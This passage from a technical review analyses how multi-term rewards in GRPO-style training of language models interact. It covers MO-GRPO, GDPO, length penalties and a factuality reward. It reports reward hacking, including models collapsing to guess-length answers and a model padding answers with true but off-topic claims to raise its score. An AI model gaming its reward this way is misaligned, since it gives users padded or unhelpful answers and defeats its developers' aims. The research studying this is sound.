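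Readability had more influence than accuracy, even though the two had equal weights. Ichihara and colleagues explain this using the correlation between each reward term and the advantage. A correlation near 1 means the update reinforces responses that score well on that term. At zero the term has no influence on the update, and below zero the update reinforces responses that score badly on it.

Let σ_i be the standard deviation of term *i* among the responses to a prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the total reward. GRPO's advantage is only a shifted and rescaled total reward, so a term has the same correlation with both. The covariance of term *i* with the total reward is the term's own variance, σ_i², plus X_i, the sum of its covariances with the other terms. To turn this into a correlation, we divide by both standard deviations:

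correlation of term *i* with the advantage = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ × σ_i).

The result is exact for an infinitely large group. For a finite group, the same formula applies with the variances and covariances of the sampled responses.

If two independent reward terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The first term's correlation with the advantage is 1/5.1, or about 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.1, or about 0.98. The update therefore mostly follows the second term, even though the designer gave both equal weights.

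A term's spread thus acts as a hidden weight. Multiplying a term by five multiplies its standard deviation by five, so a term that varies five times as much has the same effect as one with five times the weight. The term's average level has no effect. Two terms with the same range can differ greatly in influence if responses to the same prompt span most of the range on one term and a small part of it on the other.

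Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores in the translations. On the test texts, the standard deviation of jReadability was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the model and the kind of text. For TRank, the ratio was roughly 11 to 24 on literary, social media and speech texts. These figures describe variation across different texts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same text, so they are only a rough guide. But readability also varied more than accuracy throughout Sarashina's training with GRPO.

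### From neglect to active harm

A low correlation with the advantage explains why training would neglect accuracy, but not why accuracy fell. If the reward terms were independent, even the weaker one would correlate positively with the advantage and should improve slowly. The covariances between the terms explain the fall, a consequence of the formula that Ichihara and colleagues do not spell out.

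When two terms have correlation ρ, the first term's correlation with the advantage simplifies to (σ_1 + ρσ_2)/σ, which is negative when ρ is below −σ_1/σ_2. If readability has three times the standard deviation of accuracy, any correlation between them below −1/3 makes the update favour less accurate translations.

In the extreme case, the two terms are exactly opposed. If their standard deviations are 1 and 2, their covariance is −2 and the total has a variance of 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. The weaker term's correlation with the advantage is (1 − 2)/(1 × 1) = −1, and the stronger term's is (4 − 2)/(1 × 2) = 1. A response that scores higher on the weaker term therefore gets a lower advantage, even though the designer meant to reward that term.

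If training changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average score on a term changes in proportion to that term's covariance with the advantage. This covariance is negative for the weaker term, so its average score falls. Real updates don't follow this rule exactly because all responses depend on the same parameters, but the scores should usually move in the same direction. The same thing happened with the four-part question, where the weight *w* determined which term was stronger.

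Ichihara and colleagues also tested the effect of spread in a bandit problem, where a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, here with 50 options and three reward terms. Each term equaled the chosen option's value plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second term was also reduced by a tenth of the first. Over five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less variable terms slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. However, the same option was best on average for every term, so the system faced no trade-off. The noisy term only hid the information in the other two. The experiment therefore supports the claim about influence but not the claim that high variance leads a system to sacrifice one goal for another.

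Variance also does not explain why Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO on Japanese, because Ichihara and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same correlations. Dividing the whole advantage by a number does not change which term dominates it. A likely reason is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The Japanese rewards had standard deviations well below 1, so GRPO's division enlarged the advantages and made the penalty relatively weak. TRank's standard deviation was around 1 or higher, so the division mattered less, and on Chinese, Llama switched into other languages about equally often with both methods.

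Sampling more responses made the problem worse, as it did in Deng and colleagues' programming tasks. When Ichihara and colleagues raised the group size for Sarashina from 2 to 6, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores barely changed.

### Normalising each term separately

MO-GRPO computes an advantage for each term and adds them:

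A = sum over terms of (R_i − group mean of R_i) / (group standard deviation of R_i).

Each term now has a standard deviation of 1 before the terms are added. If the terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, where K is the number of terms. With two terms, the correlations are both 0.71, instead of 0.20 and 0.98. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same step and then rescales the sum across the whole training batch.

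For two terms with correlation ρ, Ichihara and colleagues' formula for MO-GRPO reduces to √((1 + ρ)/2) for both. This is never negative, so neither term can push the other down in the way just described. At ρ = −1 it is zero, because the two normalised scores cancel and every response gets an advantage of zero. In the question with four parts, the model would then learn nothing from coverage and conciseness.

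The protection does not extend to three or more terms. Suppose two terms have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.7 with a third. After separate normalisation, the first two each have a correlation of 0.82 with the advantage, but the third has a correlation of −0.30 because the overlapping pair outweighs it.

Separate normalisation also leaves the advantages unchanged if readability is scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, or if 50 is added to every score. In a plain sum, the first of these changes would multiply readability's influence by a hundred. This invariance is convenient when a term comes from a neural network whose scale means little, but it also removes any weight applied before normalisation, so weights that express priorities have to multiply the normalised terms. Normalisation also limits the effect of a penalty. If one response in a group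 of eight is not in Chinese, the readability term can subtract at most 2.65 from its advantage, however large the penalty, and a high accuracy score could offset that.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalising each term with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured once on an older dataset. The hacking disappeared, and performance was only slightly below MO-GRPO's. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, but warn that fixed values may make learning unstable when texts differ. For example, Llama's average readability score was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

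*ProMORNA* (2026) reports a similar benefit outside translation, in a model that designs mRNA molecules and receives rewards on five metrics. With a plain weighted sum, two predicted properties improved while the other metrics got worse. Training was stable with separate normalisation, but that version also included a damping mechanism, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

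### When equal influence is the wrong aim

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is unsuitable when one goal matters more than another, as with safety and style. The result can also be hard to judge, as in their instruction-following experiment, which combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a term that favoured answers close to a reference length.

| Model | Training | Reward model score | Length score |
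|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | None | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

MO-GRPO hardly changed either model. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best behaviour when two important goals oppose each other, but it also means that training achieved little, and they report no held-out measure for this task. Someone who cared mainly about answer quality and trusted the reward model could prefer Dr. GRPO.

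Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, frame the disagreement as a question of what the designer's weights apply to. If the weights apply to the raw scores, the plain sum is correct, and normalising each term separately distorts it by dividing each weight by that term's standard deviation on each prompt. A term that hardly varies on a prompt then gets a very large weight there. For example, if the accuracy scores of eight translations differ by no more than 0.001, those differences are probably noise, but after normalisation they count as much as large differences in readability.

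Normalising each reward separately can also fail to prevent the kind of collapse it was meant to stop. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Trained for correctness alone, the model solved 63.4% of test problems within four attempts. With the brevity reward included, it solved 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added and 21.7% under MO-GRPO. In both cases its responses shrank to about nine tokens, enough only for a guess.

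The spreads of the scores can explain why these results differ from the translation results. Correctness and brevity were both yes-or-no scores, whose spreads cannot differ as widely as those of TRank and BLEURT did. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that in a group of four, the standard deviation of such a score is either zero or between 0.50 and 0.58, so normalising has little to correct. Li and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to difficulty. Because a model can be brief every time it tries but can't always be correct, rewarding the two equally favours brevity.

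Their proof of this covers GRPO and Dr. GRPO but not MO-GRPO, for which they ran a simulation. In the simulation, MO-GRPO abandoned the harder goal when the chance of meeting both goals at once was 10%, but not when it was 20%. GRPO abandoned it in both cases.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drift towards easy terms when the reward is a plain sum of accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Spread is therefore only one of the factors that determine which term dominates.

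Practitioners have had mixed results as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four runs with separate normalisation, none of which beat the baseline, and recommends rewarding secondary terms only when the answer is correct. These runs are weak evidence because one was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

Other methods try to correct the balance without making every term equal. *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) adjusts the weights during training according to how much progress each goal has made. *CorrGRPO* keeps the designer's weighted sum and changes only the number that divides it. This preserves the weights, but within any one group, each term still has the same correlation with the advantage as under GRPO. It changes how much each prompt counts, but could not by itself stop readability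 from dominating a comparison between two translations of the same sentence.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between correlated reward terms so that similar terms would not count twice. With three rewards for tool calling, the training reward was 3.8% higher than with *GDPO*, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. On mathematics problems where two rewards were nearly identical, the correction gave the less important one a negative weight, and the score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

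## Short reasoning against correct answers

Separate normalisation is also the first step of GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), a training method that NVIDIA published in January 2026. *GDPO* tests the method with one reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly and another for keeping the response short, which closely resemble rewards for completeness and conciseness. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and developers want to shorten this because every token takes time and costs money.

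### The easier term wins first

A response earns one point for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, with no partial credit. The NVIDIA team trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, sampling 16 responses to each.

In the smallest model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness score dipped. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

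The early dip and the late decline probably have different causes. During the dip, correctness fell as the length score rose, which is consistent with a trade-off. During the late decline, the longest response in each batch also grew sharply, so the model got worse at both goals. *GDPO* calls this a partial training collapse and attributes it to inaccurate advantages.

The length reward probably reaches its maximum first because a model can be brief even when it can't be correct. Li and colleagues gave the same reason for their own results. Hard problems add to the imbalance. If all 16 responses are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so length alone determines the update for that problem.

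For the 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, the results on five benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 60.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 57.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
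| MATH | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 26.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Accuracy fell only on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the untrained model had exceeded the limit most often. The average total reward on AIME still rose, from 0.70 to 1.48 with GRPO and 1.53 with GDPO. Someone who pays for millions of responses might accept the lost accuracy, but someone who wants the hardest problems solved would consider the training a failure.

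GDPO's lead over GRPO on AIME is only 14 correct answers out of 480, from 16 attempts at each of the 2024 examination's 30 problems. The NVIDIA team ran a separate tool-calling experiment five times but reports no repeats for mathematics. However, GDPO also scored higher than GRPO on the other two models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with GDPO, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO.

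The experiment also lacks a run trained on correctness alone. Training on 40,000 problems should improve accuracy by itself, so the length term may have reduced accuracy by more than the comparison with the untrained model suggests.

### Adding before normalising

*GDPO* traces GRPO's weaker results to the order of its calculations. Suppose the model writes two responses to a problem, and one earns nothing. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other response earns one point or both. (The value is 0.71 instead of 1 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses minus one.) GRPO therefore reinforces a response that is both short and correct no more strongly than one that is only short.

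GDPO instead normalises each term within the group, as MO-GRPO does, then applies the weights and adds the results. At that point, a response that beats its rival on one term has an advantage of 0.71, and a response that beats it on both has 1.41. Finally, GDPO normalises these sums across the whole training batch, which stops the advantages from growing as designers add more terms. Some runs without this last step failed to converge.

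Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, giving 0.5 and 1. In the tool-calling experiment, though, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way followed the required format in 0% of test responses, compared with 76% for GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

In larger groups, GDPO also gives more influence to whichever term has the more lopsided results. If a share *p* of the responses earns a yes-or-no point, normalisation makes the gap between earning and missing it 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The gap is 2 when half the responses earn the point and 4.1 when one in 16 does. If one of 16 responses to a hard problem is correct and eight are short, correctness therefore counts about twice as much as length, whereas a plain sum counts them equally. This may be why GDPO recovered more of the lost correctness. Length gains influence in the same way when 15 of the 16 responses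 are short, which would help explain why GDPO left so few over the limit.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores, proving that, with the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total reward. Whether this is a defect depends on the designer's preference. Adding two scores with equal weights implies that a correct long response and a wrong short one are equally good, and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

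As with MO-GRPO, exactly opposed terms cancel, so GDPO does not settle a strict conflict either. *GDPO* gives an example with three responses, in which the first two satisfy one term and only the third satisfies the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. That is true of each term separately, but with equal weights the sums are zero:

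| Response | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 1 normalised | Term 2 normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |

Normalizing across the batch does not change this. The sums in every group average zero, so the batch mean is also zero, and dividing zero by the batch's standard deviation leaves zero. With unequal weights, the term with the larger weight determines which answers score higher, as in the question with four parts.

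In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object that opposing advantages cancel in GDPO. Besides the filter based on opposite signs, they offer a milder one. It divides the size of a response's summed advantage by the sum of the separate advantages' sizes, and drops the response if the ratio is below a threshold. They also shrink the update for prompts that lose many responses. In the three-response example, every ratio is zero, so the filter drops all three responses. Their summed advantages were already zero, so filtering can make a difference only when the cancellation is partial.

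The filter can also discard correct responses. Xu and colleagues found that 23% of the responses it removed with two reward terms, and 27% with three, matched the correct sequence of tool calls exactly. Their method keeps the filter but looks for pairs in which one response dominates the other, and trains the model to prefer the dominant one. When the terms strictly conflict, there are no such pairs. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still combines the terms before updating the model, so it still weights them implicitly and conflicting preferences can still interfere.

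### Lower weights and conditioned rewards

A designer who cares more about correctness could reduce the weight on length. The NVIDIA team tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned reward, which gives the length point only if the answer is correct. The table shows accuracy on AIME and then the share of responses over the length limit.

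| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the condition, reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. *GDPO* concludes that the weights have to differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

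Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*_L if it reasons at length and *p*_S if it keeps within the limit. With a weight *w* on length, the expected reward is *p*_L for long reasoning and *p*_S + *w* for short reasoning, so short reasoning has the higher expected reward whenever *w* is greater than *p*_L − *p*_S. At a weight of 0.5, long reasoning has the higher expected reward only on problems where it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and there are probably few of those. When a group contains only wrong answers, GRPO's normalisation removes the weight, so a length weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

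Under the conditioned reward, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a correct long answer earns 1, and a correct short answer earns 1 + *w*. Short reasoning therefore earns more on average only if *p*_S × (1 + *w*) is greater than *p*_L. For a problem that the model solves 30% of the time with long reasoning and 10% of the time with short reasoning, the length weight would have to exceed 2, compared with 0.2 without the conditioning. If the model can't solve the problem at all within the limit, no weight makes short reasoning earn more.

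With GDPO and equal weights, the conditioned reward raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This accuracy is slightly above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the difference is only 11 answers out of 480, so it is safer to say the model regained its accuracy than that it improved. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. One possible reason is that GRPO again gives a correct short answer no more credit than a correct long one when the only alternative is a wrong answer.

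Lowering the weight on the length point had a clearer effect once that point depended on correctness. With GRPO, each reduction brought more long responses and higher accuracy. With GDPO, the first reduction raised the share of long responses from 12.3% to 31.9%, but accuracy on AIME never went above 57.7%.

Conditioned rewards work for other pairs of terms too. The NVIDIA team used one for programming, giving the length point only to code that passed every test. Ye and colleagues, who trained models to caption images, rewarded fluent language only if the caption's length was within a set range around the length of a reference caption. They set both a minimum and a maximum because a very short caption can avoid errors by leaving things out, while a long one can cover more of the image.

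When a length term applies only to correct answers, it matters whether the term is a bonus or a penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a common formula that gives a correct answer 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer 0. If the correctness and length terms are simply added, correct answers still score higher as long as the penalty is small. But if a designer normalised the length term separately, wrong answers would get the best length score, because only correct answers incur the penalty. A bonus for short correct answers avoids this problem.

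### Penalties for every token

Another approach subtracts a little reward for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reward

R = c − 0.3 × ℓ/L,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and *L* is the maximum of 8,192. After 400 steps, the model solved 86.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 88.8% before training. Its responses had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279. By step 1,200 accuracy was down to 68.0% and the average response to 561 tokens. On AIME 2025, the model no longer solved anything.

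Lee and colleagues place much of the blame on groups in which every answer is wrong, because only the length penalty then separates the responses. The advantages stay large as the differences in length shrink, so saving ten tokens can raise a response's advantage as much as saving a thousand. Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as growing without limit when the lengths become similar, but an advantage in a group of 16 is never larger than 3.87.

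Lee and colleagues also tried a brevity bonus that applied only to correct answers. One run ended with 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens, but another with a different random seed collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Limiting the bonus to correct answers therefore does not always prevent a collapse. A bonus that grows with every token saved keeps rewarding shorter answers even when they are already brief. Their own method measures length against a running average for correct answers and lowers the bonus when accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 2,134 tokens.

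All eight runs that graded the reward for wrong answers by length collapsed, compared with one of the other six. This count only partly supports the explanation, which assumes a penalty on long wrong answers, because the formula printed for some of the eight runs penalises short ones.

Yes-or-no limits stayed stable in these experiments, and Lee and colleagues argue that such limits are safe because they offer no reward for going further below the limit. But Li and colleagues saw a collapse under a 200-token limit, so such limits are not always safe.

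Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a graded length reward, scaled to the shortest and longest responses in each group. The reward also encouraged wrong answers to be shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that this could intensify reward hacking, and supports rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

For the later Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated between training with a token budget and training without one, which cut output by 25% to 30% without lowering performance. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes another way to limit secondary reward terms, used when training a model to divide work among several copies. One term rewarded the model for starting copies. The model could collect this reward by starting many copies without dividing the work sensibly, so a second term rewarded copies for finishing their tasks. Moonshot reduced the weights on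 both terms to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result.

Other designs change when the length pressure applies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes GRPO-λ, which penalises length only on the problems that the model already solves most reliably, and another method that writes a token budget into each prompt. *DUET* (2026) cites work in which delaying the length pressure until the model was producing correct answers cut length by 33% to 40% with no loss of accuracy.

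### Truncation and the training method

Several of the NVIDIA researchers had already tried a harsher rule in *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They cut off every response at 4,000 tokens and gave zero reward to any that had not finished. Wrong answers also earned nothing, however short they were. *DUET* points out that under a fixed limit, sound but unfinished reasoning scores the same as a wrong answer.

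With ordinary GRPO, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME kept falling under this rule. Liu and colleagues identified three causes and changed the training method to address them. Cutting responses off made the rewards noisier, so they normalised advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group. GRPO's clipping suppressed words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so they let the probability of such words rise further in each update. At the start of training, nearly half the problems had no successful response among 16, so they replaced these problems, and those where every response succeeded, with others.

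The resulting model scored 55.6% on AIME, compared with 55.4% before training, and its average response fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the form of the penalty. When they tried other penalties with the improved method, each one only moved the model along the same Pareto front between accuracy and length.

In the AIME results for GDPO, changing the reward traded length for accuracy. Across the different weights and the conditioned reward, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% as the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Switching from GRPO to GDPO with the same reward usually improved both accuracy and adherence to the limit. The collapses that Lee and colleagues observed suggest that changing the reward doesn't always produce this trade-off, since some forms of penalty can ruin a model if the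 training method stays the same.

### Are the terms incompatible?

In these experiments, a reply containing only the right number earns the reward for both correctness and brevity. The two conflict because the model needs to write out its working to find that number. Answering every part of a question conflicts with brevity more directly, because the answers themselves take up words.

The conflict depends on the model as well as on the reward. In a small-scale experiment, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same length penalty to two checkpoints from one training run. The later checkpoint had already learned to write correct answers of medium length, and the penalty made it accurate and fast. Training failed on the earlier checkpoint, which had not yet learned this.

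Several results show that models can drop much of their reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 46.5% while its responses shrank from 9,988 tokens to 4,367. Training without a length penalty gave 45.7% and 6,613 tokens, so most of the accuracy gain came from the other rewards, but the penalty didn't lower accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports shorter responses with minimal loss of accuracy on tasks outside mathematics.

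Part of the reduction in reasoning length comes from attempts that were failing anyway. In *DLER*, wrong responses to AIME problems fell from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, while correct responses fell from 245 to 108. Long reasoning can also make individual answers less reliable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that as reasoning grew longer, the model's most common answer to a problem became more accurate, but individual answers varied more around it, so the accuracy of a single response did not rise steadily with length.

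Beyond some point, pushing for shorter responses lowers accuracy. A harsher penalty in *Stepwise Penalization* cut responses to 2,930 tokens but lost nearly all of the improvement, leaving accuracy at 42.7%. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), the tightest of several token budgets gave the lowest accuracy on MATH-500, 86.6%, compared with 88.8% for a looser one. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also found that too strong a penalty made responses much shorter but left little improvement in performance, while a penalty a third as strong kept most of the gains.

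Shortening a stronger model's reasoning can lower its accuracy sooner. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, its accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model. Combining the original model's parameters with part of the changes from training restored accuracy to 66.7%. This lengthened the average AIME response from 3,867 tokens to 5,013, still about half the original length.

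The remaining conflict is mostly in hard problems. Lee and colleagues' most successful method shortened responses by 79% at the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, while accuracy stayed at 97.7%. At the hardest level, it shortened responses by 53%, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

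## Factual accuracy against detail and relevance

Cutting short a model's working on a mathematics problem can make the answer wrong, but a short answer is safer when the model answers factual questions from memory. A model can write one sentence about a hospital without error, but an answer with fifty facts will probably get some of them wrong. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, tried to design a reward that would make answers accurate without making them short. They also trained models on partial versions of the reward, which shows what the answers lost under each.

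### A reward with three terms

The reward relies on VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate factual claims, searches the web for each one, and asks a language model whether the results support it. Let *T* be the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the search results support. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. Any other answer earns

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win.

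The first term is the answer's precision, the share of its claims that have support. The added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third term is a proxy for relevance and general quality, where *win* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights on detail and relevance are λ and μ.

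The table leaves out the third term and uses natural logarithms.

| Answer | F | T | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, true | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| Ten claims, all true | 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| Fifty claims, 40 true | 40 | 50 | 0.784 | 0.821 | 1.156 |
| Fifty claims, all true | 50 | 50 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.374 |

When λ, the weight on detail, is 0 or 0.01, an answer with ten true claims scores higher than one with fifty claims, ten of them false. The longer answer scores higher once λ passes about 0.095. An answer with fifty true claims beats both at every weight, so precision and detail conflict only because the model's knowledge is limited.

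The single true claim scores only 0.5 because of the added 1. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that at any fixed precision the first term rises with the number of claims, so the formula favours longer answers even when λ is zero.

If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding another claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being supported is above 73% with λ at 0, 72% with λ at 0.01, or 65% with λ at 0.1. These thresholds are the same whatever the claim is about, so a model that knows little about the question can raise its reward by switching to a subject it knows well.

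Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The opening claim alone would score 0.50 on the first term. Adding thirty true claims about immigration law would raise that score to 31/32, or 0.97, and also increase the detail term.

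### What each term did

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it to imitate the most accurate of its own answers. They then trained it with Dr. GRPO on about 4,000 factual questions, sampling four answers to each. The results are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

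| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
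| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although the fine-tuning beforehand had reduced them to 17.5, with precision at 55.9% and a win rate of 51.0%. Adding the detail term then raised both precision and detail, even though the two goals were supposed to conflict. Anyone tracking only these two quantities would have seen steady improvement, while the win rate fell from 50.0% to 43.5% and then to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added correct but general statements with less bearing on the question, so the gains in precision and detail came at the expense of relevance, which neither term measured.

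The size of the second drop is less certain than its direction. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, and Dr. GRPO, unlike ordinary GRPO, does not rescale small differences. Chen and colleagues give one result per setting, so chance may account for part of the change. But the same small weight also raised the number of supported claims from 29.0 to 32.8 when the relevance term was present. The win rate is also a broad measure, and GPT-4o may have marked the answers down for vagueness as well as irrelevance.

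The off-topic answers are only partly a compositional hack. The detail term alone doesn't penalise false claims, since it counts only *F*, and a model can score well on the precision term alone by making a few safe claims. Together the two terms favour many safe claims, and a model with limited knowledge of the subject has to go off topic to find them. But the win rate had already dropped when precision was the only term.

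### Adding a term to repair a hack

Chen and colleagues had included the detail term to prevent short answers. It increased detail, but it also added to the reward for padding. Replacing it with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, though precision was 1.6 points lower and there was one fewer supported claim than with precision alone. A new term helps if it measures the quality that is getting worse, and the designer may not know which quality that is until after a run.

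The relevance term also has to outweigh the reward the model can gain by ignoring relevance. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. With λ also at 0.1, an answer can gain the same amount by increasing its supported claims from 16 to about 45, so padding can make up for losing the comparison. In that run, the win rate fell to 45.7%. With λ at 0.01, making up for a loss would take about 22,000 times as many claims, and the win rate stayed above 50%.

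Preventing short answers in another way had a similar side effect. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They chose pairs whose answers differed in precision but had similar lengths, so that the model would not simply learn to write less. Precision reached 67.8% with 25.7 supported claims, but the win rate dropped to 37.8%.

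The recovery to 54.4% is weaker evidence than the earlier drop because, when the reward included a relevance term, the model trained on almost the same comparison that the win rate measures, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge instead of GPT-4o. The win rate was a held-out measure only in the runs without that term. Chen and colleagues used a different judge for the evaluation partly to check that the gains would carry over. They acknowledge that the study depends on automatic evaluators and that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They did no human validation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per response.

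Other designs change how the reward counts detail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage of a checklist of facts relevant to the question. An irrelevant fact earns nothing for coverage, but if true, it can still raise a separate term, the share of claims that are true. Ryu, Kim and colleagues added precision to a coverage reward in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) and found that a harmonic mean of the two preserved more coverage than a plain average.

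### An independent reproduction

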